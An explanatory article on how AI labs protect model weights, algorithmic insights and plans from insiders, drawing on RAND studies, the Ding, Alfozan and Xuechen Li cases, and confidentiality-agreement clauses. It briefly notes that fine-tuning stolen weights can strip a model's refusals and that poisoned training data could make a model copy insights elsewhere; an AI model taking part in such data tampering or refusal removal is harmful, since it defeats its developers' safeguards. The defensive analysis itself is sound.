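# Confidentiality agreements and personnel security at AI labs

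## What AI labs keep secret and why technical controls do not cover it

Personnel security consists of measures to reduce the risk from insiders, meaning anyone, including contractors, with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. These measures include background checks, training, monitoring, duties to report suspicious approaches and procedures for departing staff. AI companies combine them with confidentiality agreements (also called non-disclosure agreements, or NDAs), contracts in which a person promises not to disclose or misuse specified information. Security specialists worry about loyal researchers who talk too freely at conferences as well as insiders who sell files.

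The same companies also use technical controls, which are safeguards enforced by hardware or software, such as encryption, access permissions and limits on outgoing data. Good technical controls can keep outsiders from opening a file, but they offer much less protection against an engineer whose job requires opening it. How much protection they offer in that case depends on the kind of secret the engineer works with.

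### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American policy research organisation RAND, puts the reported cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models at the time. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so someone who stole the weights would avoid nearly all of the expense.

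A stolen copy of a model also runs without the developer's monitoring, and further training can remove the refusals the developer built in, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A thief still needs some hardware, some skill and the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, though the structure of the weights may reveal part of it. Inside a company, the people who work with weights include model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. Nevo said that in 2024 hundreds of people had access even at the labs that took security most seriously.

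An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

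A stolen insight can improve every model a thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. The RAND team gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have made each of their own language models far more usable. However, a thief needs chips, data and engineers to exploit an insight, and someone without them may have to sell it to others.

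A small research team can sometimes keep an insight to itself. More often, the engineers who implement it and the staff who run the computing systems also need to know it, and leadership sees it in a slide deck.

Plans are a looser category that includes research priorities, release dates and hardware purchases. Executives and board members know these plans and often share them only in conversation. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers quickly concluded that AI companies need tighter control over what employees can access. A rival that knows a lab's plans can time its own releases around them, and a foreign government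 can use them to identify which people and projects to target.

AI labs also keep some research findings secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld both their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Still, someone who learned the method could start work on an attack while much of the internet still used older encryption, and a short description might be enough to begin.

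### Two terabytes and a few sentences

In practice, weights and insights differ mostly in size. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, fills a 2-terabyte file, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, which is long enough for somebody to notice, and a company can make it take much longer. For staff who need to run their own code on the weights, Nevo proposed a secure server that sends back perhaps 100 bits per second, reasoning that a person cannot take in more than that. At that rate, copying the file would take about 5,000 years.

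A training method written out in 500 words is roughly 24,000 bits, which would pass through the same limit in four minutes. Its author remembers the method and could disclose it without using the server.

Anthropic put a milder form of the idea into practice when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights. Security systems detect unusual traffic and can block it. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before somebody noticed.

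Size is a weaker defence than the raw figure suggests, because a thief may not want the whole file. Nevo pointed out that models still work reasonably well when compressed to a quarter of their size. Many large models also consist of several "expert" parts, and one in eight of these might be enough for a narrow purpose. Together, these savings would shrink 2 terabytes to about 63 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection carries in a little over eight minutes. Under the 100-bit limit, the transfer would still take more than a century and a half, so size protects the weights only if the company also restricts how fast data can leave.

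A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorise, but some valuable insights are short enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in RAND's second study thought an idea like the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND's first study had already set architecture aside as harder to protect than weights, partly because it can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

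### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Both RAND studies sort attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and match each class with a security level meant to stop it. The levels run from SL1 to SL5 for weights and from ISL1 to ISL5 for insights.

| Attacker class | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1, ISL1 |
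| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | SL2, ISL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3, ISL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields, one year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4, ISL4 |
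| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5, ISL5 |

RAND defines a system at levels 1 to 4 as one that will "likely" stop the class of attacker for its level, or most of that class's operations. At level 5, the standard is only that one could plausibly make such a claim about the system. The levels for insights supplement those for weights, and a company may aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, for example. Neither scale determines which secrets deserve which level, so a company has to judge that for itself.

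The table lists a disgruntled employee, who may have no hacking skill and no budget, alongside a syndicate of ten professionals with a million dollars. RAND explains that the employee has access instead of money, and that a robust defence against either costs a company about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

That reasoning fits an insider who acts alone or with modest help, but it fits poorly when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee or trains a promising candidate to apply for a job. Such an operation has a state's resources behind it and belongs at OC4 or OC5, so a company at level 3 should not conclude that it has dealt with insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address planted operatives only at ISL4, and concede that they are hard to detect even at that level.

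### What the experts judged, and how

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, the team listed 38 attack vectors, which are single techniques that an attacker can chain together. The team then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker. Each score is the rough chance that one operation could carry out the technique against an average technology company with only basic security. Most of the experts commented on a minority of the techniques, and RAND treats the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average.

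The experts disagreed widely about human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people through bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates or steered conversation. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it.

The 2026 study asked similar questions about insights. Twenty experts took part, ten of them at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten through written worksheets, and the team held longer interviews with eight experts. Participants judged which techniques were feasible for which attackers and which defences would help. The resulting list has 44 attack vectors. Thirty-eight come from the framework for weights and six are specific to insights:

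- former employees who carry knowledge away
- elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation to draw out a secret
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading another person's screen
- tampering with training data so that a model later copies insights to somewhere less secure

Only the tampering is an attack on software. The others work through what people say, display or remember.

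Workshop participants consistently put human intelligence gathering at the top of their concerns. They also rated former employees, exposed passwords and misconfigured systems as feasible routes for every class of attacker, down to an amateur with $1,000. Even amateurs can use these routes because they result from the company's own failures and require little skill.

These are expert judgments, and nobody has measured how often anyone uses these techniques or how often they succeed. The team collected yes-or-no answers on each technique and converted the totals to a five-point scale, so a high score means that many of the experts thought the technique feasible. Three of the twenty experts specialised in human-intelligence attacks and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the panel probably knew more about espionage than about the daily work of a research team. The second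 study does not independently confirm the first, because it takes most of its list from the first and the two share two authors.

The experts on the panel overwhelmingly agreed that personnel security is important, and this finding is more credible because they were willing to disagree about other measures. Participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential for defending against states.

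### Why some protection has to act on people

The case for personnel security does not depend on the scores. It rests on a short argument:

1. A secret is of no use to a company unless somebody works with it, so the company must authorise some people to see it.
2. A technical control can check who is asking, from which machine and for what, but the request alone does not reveal why. An engineer who opens a training script to fix a bug and an engineer who opens it to copy it for a competitor send the same request, and the software grants both.
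3. The risk that remains therefore depends on the person: on what they intend, on whether somebody is bribing or threatening them, and on whether they know what they should not discuss.
4. A company that wants to reduce this remaining risk has to do something about people.

Nevo illustrated the problem with a hypothetical chief executive who can name 50 employees and is 98 percent confident of each that they would not leak the weights. The chance that none of the 50 leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64 percent. In general, if each of *n* people has a probability *p* of staying loyal, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − *pⁿ*.

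The 98 percent is an illustration, and Nevo gave no time period for it. The calculation also assumes that people act independently, but colleagues notice one another's behaviour and occasionally conspire. For 300 people, the formula makes a leak almost certain, which suggests that the figure is too pessimistic for ordinary staff. The formula is more useful for seeing what a company can change. Personnel security tries to raise *p*, the confidence in each person, while engineering can lower *n*, the number of people. To hold the risk at about 5 percent, a company would need 99.9 percent confidence in each of 50 people, but only 99 percent in each of five.

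The argument shows that technical controls leave a gap, but not whether a contract or a background check fills it. Showing that would take evidence about each measure. The second step also has an exception, because some controls work without any knowledge of motive. A cap on outgoing data stops a bulk copy whether the person behind it is a spy or merely careless, and a rule that two people must approve each access forces a lone thief to find an accomplice.

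Personnel measures cannot prevent every loss either, since some involve no insider. In distillation, an outsider trains a new model on an existing model's answers, obtained through the same public service that paying customers use. US agencies say that six China-based firms used this method on a large scale to extract capabilities from leading American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

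### How far better engineering can answer the argument

Companies can largely let people use model weights without letting them take the weights. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot uses the weights but can't copy the file, and Nevo advised companies to treat more of their own staff the same way. The advice was to keep all copies in one controlled system, reduce the number of people who can read the full weights, and give everyone else more limited access. Many tasks can run through code that security staff have checked in advance. Researchers who want to write their own code can use a server that limits how fast data can leave. The few who need unrestricted access to the weights can work in an isolated room and leave the data there.

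Confidential computing goes further by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the hardware, which holds the key and runs only approved code. In principle, nobody ever handles a readable copy. In 2024 Nevo found the industry almost uniformly enthusiastic about this but warned that the hardware was not yet ready. He also listed risks that would remain, including sophisticated physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from such things as a chip's power use. His list also included the people the company trusts to set up the system and approve the right code.

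Technical controls leave only a few people with access to the weights, but never none, and those few hold a great deal of power. By May 2025, Anthropic required two people to authorise access to weights, and it said in the same announcement that it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

Technical controls mostly fail to protect insights. From level 2 upwards, RAND's standard requires weights to be kept only on servers, never on laptops, which removes a whole family of attacks. Nothing comparable is available for a training method that exists in code on developers' machines, internal documentation, messages between colleagues and the memories of the people who devised it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call complete isolation of insights "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible". Plans and unreleased findings are similarly hard to protect. A company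 can restrict access to a report on a cryptographic weakness, but the people who found the weakness still know what it is.

A scientist can run a model on a locked server without ever seeing its weights, but cannot improve a training method without knowing how it works. Technical controls still offer some protection by keeping code off personal devices and by letting some staff run a procedure without seeing its details. Compartmentalisation, which limits each person's access to the information they need, reduces the number of people who know a whole method. But the people at the centre of the work will still know it, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs, often without recognising that any of it was secret.

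## Cases in which insiders took or tried to take AI secrets

Most of the documented cases involve copied files or hidden recorders, because knowledge that someone takes from a company in their head rarely produces a court record. The case with the fullest record is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, which are valuable information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The most recent criminal case, against the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, has not reached trial, and the law presumes him innocent.

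### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. His job included making graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently. This required confidential details of the hardware and the software that manages it, so Google authorised him to see them. Much of the public account comes from the prosecution's version of events in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which expanded and replaced the original charges. The verdict supports the indictment's central claim that Ding stole trade secrets, but not necessarily every detail.

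Prosecutors alleged that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. They sorted the trade secrets in those files into seven categories, including the design of Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer. None of the categories covered model weights. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reported that the government later counted 1,255 documents, totaling an estimated 14,000 pages.

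That averages fewer than four documents a day over the whole period, which would not have triggered a limit on outgoing data designed to stop someone from copying out a two-terabyte model.

Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because a scanning tool would classify a new PDF made from notes as personal notes rather than a Google design document.

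Google had safeguards in place. It restricted the files in question to employees whose work related to them. Every employee signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", use it only for Google's benefit, keep no copies after leaving and take on no conflicting outside business. Ding signed his in February 2019, three months before he started, and signed the company's code of conduct the day after. Google also trained staff to protect its secrets when they joined and periodically afterwards.

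Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers to and from its network. Automated tools and human analysts compared employees' badge records with the internet addresses they logged in from, to flag accounts that appeared to be in two places at once. Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China.

Within a month of the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, was emailing Ding about a job as chief technology officer. The offer was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing clusters of AI chips. He told Google about neither company.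 A Zhisuan document from November 2023 referred to Google's computing platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google caught up with him by stages:

- **2 December 2023:** Ding, in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected it.
- **8 December:** He told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted any non-public Google information in his possession, and did not mention the 1,000 earlier files.
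- **14 December:** He booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January.
- **26 December:** He resigned, giving 5 January as his last day.
- **29 December:** Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing a month earlier. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.
- **6 January 2024:** The FBI searched his home, the day before his flight.

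Google found the main theft about 19 months after it began, and three weeks after questioning Ding about a smaller one. The uploads were in its own records, and its failure was mainly in not searching them until somebody had a reason to. The clearest missed chance was the interview on 8 December, when an investigator who had caught Ding sending files to one private account accepted his signed statement about the rest. Some time that month, Ding downloaded the earlier files from his cloud account to his personal laptop.

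Google's investigators then watched camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building and saw that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, making it appear that he was working in the office while he was in China. That employee told Google that Ding had asked for the favour. The indictment does not allege that the colleague knew about the files. A badge reader is easy to defeat if a co-worker is willing to help, and the co-worker may think they are only covering for an absence.

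### What the courts decided about Ding

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). In February 2025 they increased the theft counts to seven, one for each category of trade secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage. To commit economic espionage, the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

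At trial, Ding's defence argued that the more than 100 documents at issue did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law. It did not rely on denying that he had copied documents. "You can be a bad employee," his lawyer told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jurors took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

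Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions because of the timing of the evidence. Ding's uploads ended in spring 2023, but the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese government bodies dated from September of that year onwards. It included a presentation that cited national AI policies and an application to a state-sponsored talent programme. Prosecutors argued that a reasonable jury could find he had conceived the plan as early as May 2022, and that the download to his laptop in December 2023 continued the same crime. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by spring, and that the government had never told the jury the December download was itself a theft.

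In June 2026 the judge denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial but left the question of intent for a later ruling, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he threw out all seven espionage counts, but the seven theft convictions stand. He wrote that the trial had given no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to hand secrets to any official. The evidence suggested only that, late in 2023, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", he wrote in a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

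Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description ought to worry a security team more than one of an expert spy would, because a disorganised thief, with no sign of a state's help, took some 14,000 pages from one of the world's best-resourced technology companies and kept them for months.

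On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts his fine at $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). By then Ding was appealing his conviction.

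### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors say he hid a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco that he had no authority to enter. Meetings there frequently covered unpublished research, product plans, dealings with government and commercial relationships, according to the complaint summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). If the allegation is true, he was trying to capture plans and judgments that executives discussed aloud, which file permissions cannot protect.

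OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September 2026, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The company concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery.

In the complaint, prosecutors also allege that on 5 October, after the discovery, Alfozan went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. They say he left a bag unattended in another room the same day, and that security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) summarises the San Francisco prosecutors' release that made these details public. The prosecutors also allege that, before the device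 was placed, he had repeatedly used a workplace productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars.

On this account, the barrier around the room did not keep out an employee who was already inside the building, and neither the camera footage nor the queries led anyone to stop him before he put the recorder in place. Someone physically found the recorder within days, far sooner than Google discovered Ding's uploads. The amount it captured before then is not public.

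Federal authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. OpenAI fired him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The offence carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anything said in the room was a trade secret or that a foreign government would have benefited. The espionage case against Ding failed on the second of these points.

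In the announcement of the charge, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, nonetheless promised to safeguard American intellectual property "from foreign threats", and the head of the San Francisco prosecutors' office called protecting such technology a matter of national security. But the complaint itself does not allege spying, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) pointed out.

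In a filing about custody on 18 October, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They suggested that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They said their investigation was continuing and could lead to "additional serious charges".

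They also pointed to the family's travel plans. The FBI says Alfozan, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) that his wife and infant son left in October on business-class tickets, which prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would fail to appear in court and ordered him held.

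Five weeks later the same judge released him. The defence had argued in a new motion that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, or for speculation that he was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that he still had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia, and that the defence presumed "without support" that their investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays both positions from CNBC's reporting.

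On 24 November Tse set a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half himself and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The bail ruling did not decide whether he was guilty. His lawyer, David Rizk, said the defence looked forward to fighting the case.

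The public record so far supports a detailed accusation that one engineer planted a recorder, but not the claim that a state sent him, which many commentators treated as settled in October.

### Engineers who move between rivals

Most AI engineers who take something valuable when they leave probably take it to another company in the industry, and the dispute goes to civil court. In August 2025 xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in California. Li had helped develop xAI's chatbot, Grok, and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage in July, shortly before he resigned, and then deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying. xAI said that it discovered the copying in August, after he had left, when it reviewed its security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting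 that he had taken files. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

As in Ding's case, the logs recorded the copying but did not prevent it. xAI did review them within weeks, in time to ask a court to keep Li away from the relevant work, but Li had already copied the files off the company's machines.

xAI sued OpenAI as well that September, alleging that it had hired away several employees, Li among them, to get at xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint, with permission to file an improved one, because xAI had not alleged enough about what OpenAI itself had done. A company may have good evidence that an engineer took files and still have none that the new employer asked for them or used them. The second claim is much harder to establish from outside, since the relevant records sit on a competitor's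 computers.

In October 2026 OpenAI was the accuser, in an allegation about a former employee who had returned to Apple. Apple denied it.

### An earlier case at Twitter

States recruited insiders at technology companies before AI secrets became valuable. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. Abouammo had managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, and Alzabarah was an engineer. The Saudi side wanted private information about users, including critics of the government. Prosecutors alleged that Alzabarah looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015.

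Twitter learned of the problem late that year, when intelligence officials warned it about Alzabarah, as The New York Times reported in 2018. The company questioned him in December and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial on the charges. Ding came within a day of boarding a flight to Beijing. In both cases, the employer alerted the suspect to its suspicions by interviewing him while he was still free to travel.

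A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. The federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled on his case in December 2024, and he then took it to the Supreme Court. Lawyers filed the record there in January 2026, collected in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). The case is a precedent for a foreign government recruiting staff with ordinary access, but it did not involve the theft of AI technology. No one has yet proved in an American court that an insider at an AI company stole its secrets for a foreign state.

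### The cases side by side

| Person and employer | Access | Taken or sought | Measure that fell short | What exposed it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Authorised to see data-centre designs | 1,255 documents on chips and the software that runs them | Review of transfer logs; reliance on a signed statement of deletion | An upload from China, then news of his pitch to investors | Guilty of seven thefts; acquitted of espionage; sentenced September 2026; appealing |
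| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Inside the building, with no authority to use the room | Executives' conversations | Control of entry to the room; attention to camera footage | Staff found the recorder | Awaiting trial on an interception charge; released on bond November 2026 |
| Xuechen Li, xAI (alleged) | Worked on the Grok chatbot | Confidential files | Control of copying to personal storage | A review of security logs | Civil suit; temporary limits on his work from September 2025; related suit against OpenAI dismissed February 2026 with leave to amend |
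| Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Staff access to user data | Private data on users | Limits on which staff could look up accounts | A warning to Twitter from intelligence officials in late 2015 | Abouammo convicted 2022, case before the Supreme Court in January 2026; Alzabarah left the country |

The cases in the table came to light in large part through luck and the insiders' own carelessness. Ding pitched a competing company to a room full of investors while still employed by Google. According to prosecutors, Alfozan returned to look for a device that security staff had already found, and left a second one in a bag with his identification. More careful insiders are less likely to be caught and so to appear in the table.

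### Why the cases cannot give a theft rate

It is tempting to count these cases and conclude that theft by insiders is rare, or to read about them in quick succession and conclude that it is everywhere. Neither follows, because an incident has to pass several filters before the public hears of it. Suppose that *N* thefts take place over some period. The employer detects a fraction *d* of them and takes a fraction *r* of those to the police or a court. A fraction *c* of the reported cases then leads to a public charge or lawsuit. The expected number of visible cases is

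*visible cases = N × d × r × c*

If each of the three fractions were one half, one theft in eight would become known, and two known cases would suggest about 16 thefts. If each were one tenth, only one in a thousand would become known, and the same two cases would suggest 2,000. These fractions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Calculating a rate of theft would also require a denominator, such as the number of people with access to secrets each year, which AI companies do not publish.

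The filters distort which kinds of cases become public, as well as how many. Copying leaves logs and a recorder is a physical object, but a conversation over dinner leaves no such evidence, so the known cases mostly involve files and devices. They underrepresent secrets that people obtain from other people, which worried the experts RAND consulted most.

Employers have reasons to keep quiet about the cases they detect. A public case reveals a weakness to customers and investors, and litigation risks exposing more of the secret. But a company may be eager to sue if the thief has gone to a rival, since the suit also slows the rival down. That motive is a reason to read such complaints cautiously.

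Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. Announcing the charge against Alfozan, the FBI's director called protecting American AI technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. An agency with that priority will look hardest at suspects with foreign ties, so their cases will fill the public record whether or not they steal more often than others. The fact that both criminal defendants at AI companies are foreign nationals is therefore poor evidence about which employees pose the greater risk. A company that used it to decide whom to watch would be mistaking the government's investigative priorities for evidence of risk.

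Thefts also take time to come to light. Ding was first indicted 22 months after his first upload. If that gap is typical, thefts in 2026 may not become public until 2028, and any tally will be least complete for recent years, when the secrets have been worth most. But a tally of headlines would also include alleged thefts or motives that no court has accepted. Half of the counts against Ding, for example, eventually failed.

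The bias matters most for judging safeguards. Some measure failed in every case in the table, because an employee who considers copying a file and decides against it never appears in court. Ding broke the confidentiality agreement he signed, but many other Google engineers signed the same terms, and his case alone cannot show whether the agreement restrained any of them.

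## What a confidentiality agreement does and what it cannot do

The confidentiality agreement that Linwei Ding signed at Google was ordinary. A more detailed one became public when xAI sued Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) includes his signed copy as an attachment and quotes its main clauses. Li signed it on 26 February 2024, the day he started. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) is a second example, for consultants instead of employees.

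### The clauses

Employees at xAI promise to protect "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company. This includes source code, formulas, know-how and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Anthropic's definition for consultants is narrower. It covers what Anthropic discloses to the consultant, if somebody identified it as confidential or the consultant should have realised that it was. It excludes anything the consultant already knew, found in public, got legitimately from someone else or worked out independently. A catch-all like xAI's protects the company if its lawyers forget to list something, but an engineer who reads it learns almost nothing about which secrets matter most.

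xAI's employees and Anthropic's consultants may use confidential information only for their work. An xAI employee needs express permission from an officer of the company to disclose or publish it for any other purpose. Anthropic's consultants must take at least reasonable care of the information and promptly report any leak. They may disclose it under a court order, usually after warning Anthropic. Federal law protects certain reports to the government whatever a contract says.

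The confidentiality duty at xAI continues after the job ends, and the clauses the company quotes give no end date. Anthropic's confidentiality clause expires five years after the contract takes effect, so a consultant on a long engagement might learn a secret only months before the duty to keep it ends. Trade-secret law could still apply, but the consultant could argue that the duty had lapsed.

Departing xAI staff must return every document, device and copy. Anyone who kept confidential material on a personal computer or account must give xAI a copy, permanently delete their own and let the company check. They also sign a certificate saying they have searched diligently and returned everything. Li signed his on 1 August 2025, a week after he allegedly copied the files. xAI says it relied on the certificate and let him leave without further investigation, much as Google accepted Ding's statement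 that he had deleted its files. Asking for a certificate may leave a company worse off if it accepts the signature instead of checking its logs.

AI researchers create many of the secrets they keep, so a promise to protect only what the company tells them would not cover some of the most valuable material. An invention clause covers this material by giving the company ownership of it. Anthropic's consultants assign to the company whatever they devise, alone or with others, in connection with their work for it. ELinfonet's *Confidentiality & Invention-Assignment Agreement*, a sample contract for employees, exempts inventions that employees develop entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment or information, and that do not relate to the employer's business. Several states require this exception. An AI researcher's personal machine learning projects would rarely meet the last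 condition.

Some agreements add duties that apply after someone leaves. One that CapEdge reproduces bars former employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year and lets the company tell a new employer about their obligations. Anthropic bars consultants from doing similar work for other frontier AI companies for six months after the contract ends, or for the length of the contract if that is shorter. The law of the consultant's home state governs the contract, so the bar on later work is probably void for consultants from California.

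### What a company gains from the signature

The simplest benefit of a confidentiality agreement is notice, since people who have signed one cannot easily say they did not know they held secrets. But an agreement that defines everything as confidential gives weak notice. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Jackson, Baskin and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to catalogue their secrets and assign custodians to them, and warns that contracts are only as strong as the practical measures behind them.

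The agreement also lets the company sue for breach of contract. The company has to show that the person broke a promise and caused harm, but not that the information was a trade secret. That helps with material such as a hiring plan, which may be sensitive without meeting the legal definition of a trade secret. Ding's lawyers challenged that definition at his criminal trial, but an employer suing for breach of contract can often avoid the argument.

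If the company does want to claim a trade secret, the agreement is part of the proof. Under section 1839 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, information qualifies only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. xAI attached several employee agreements to its revised complaint against OpenAI as evidence of such measures, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*.

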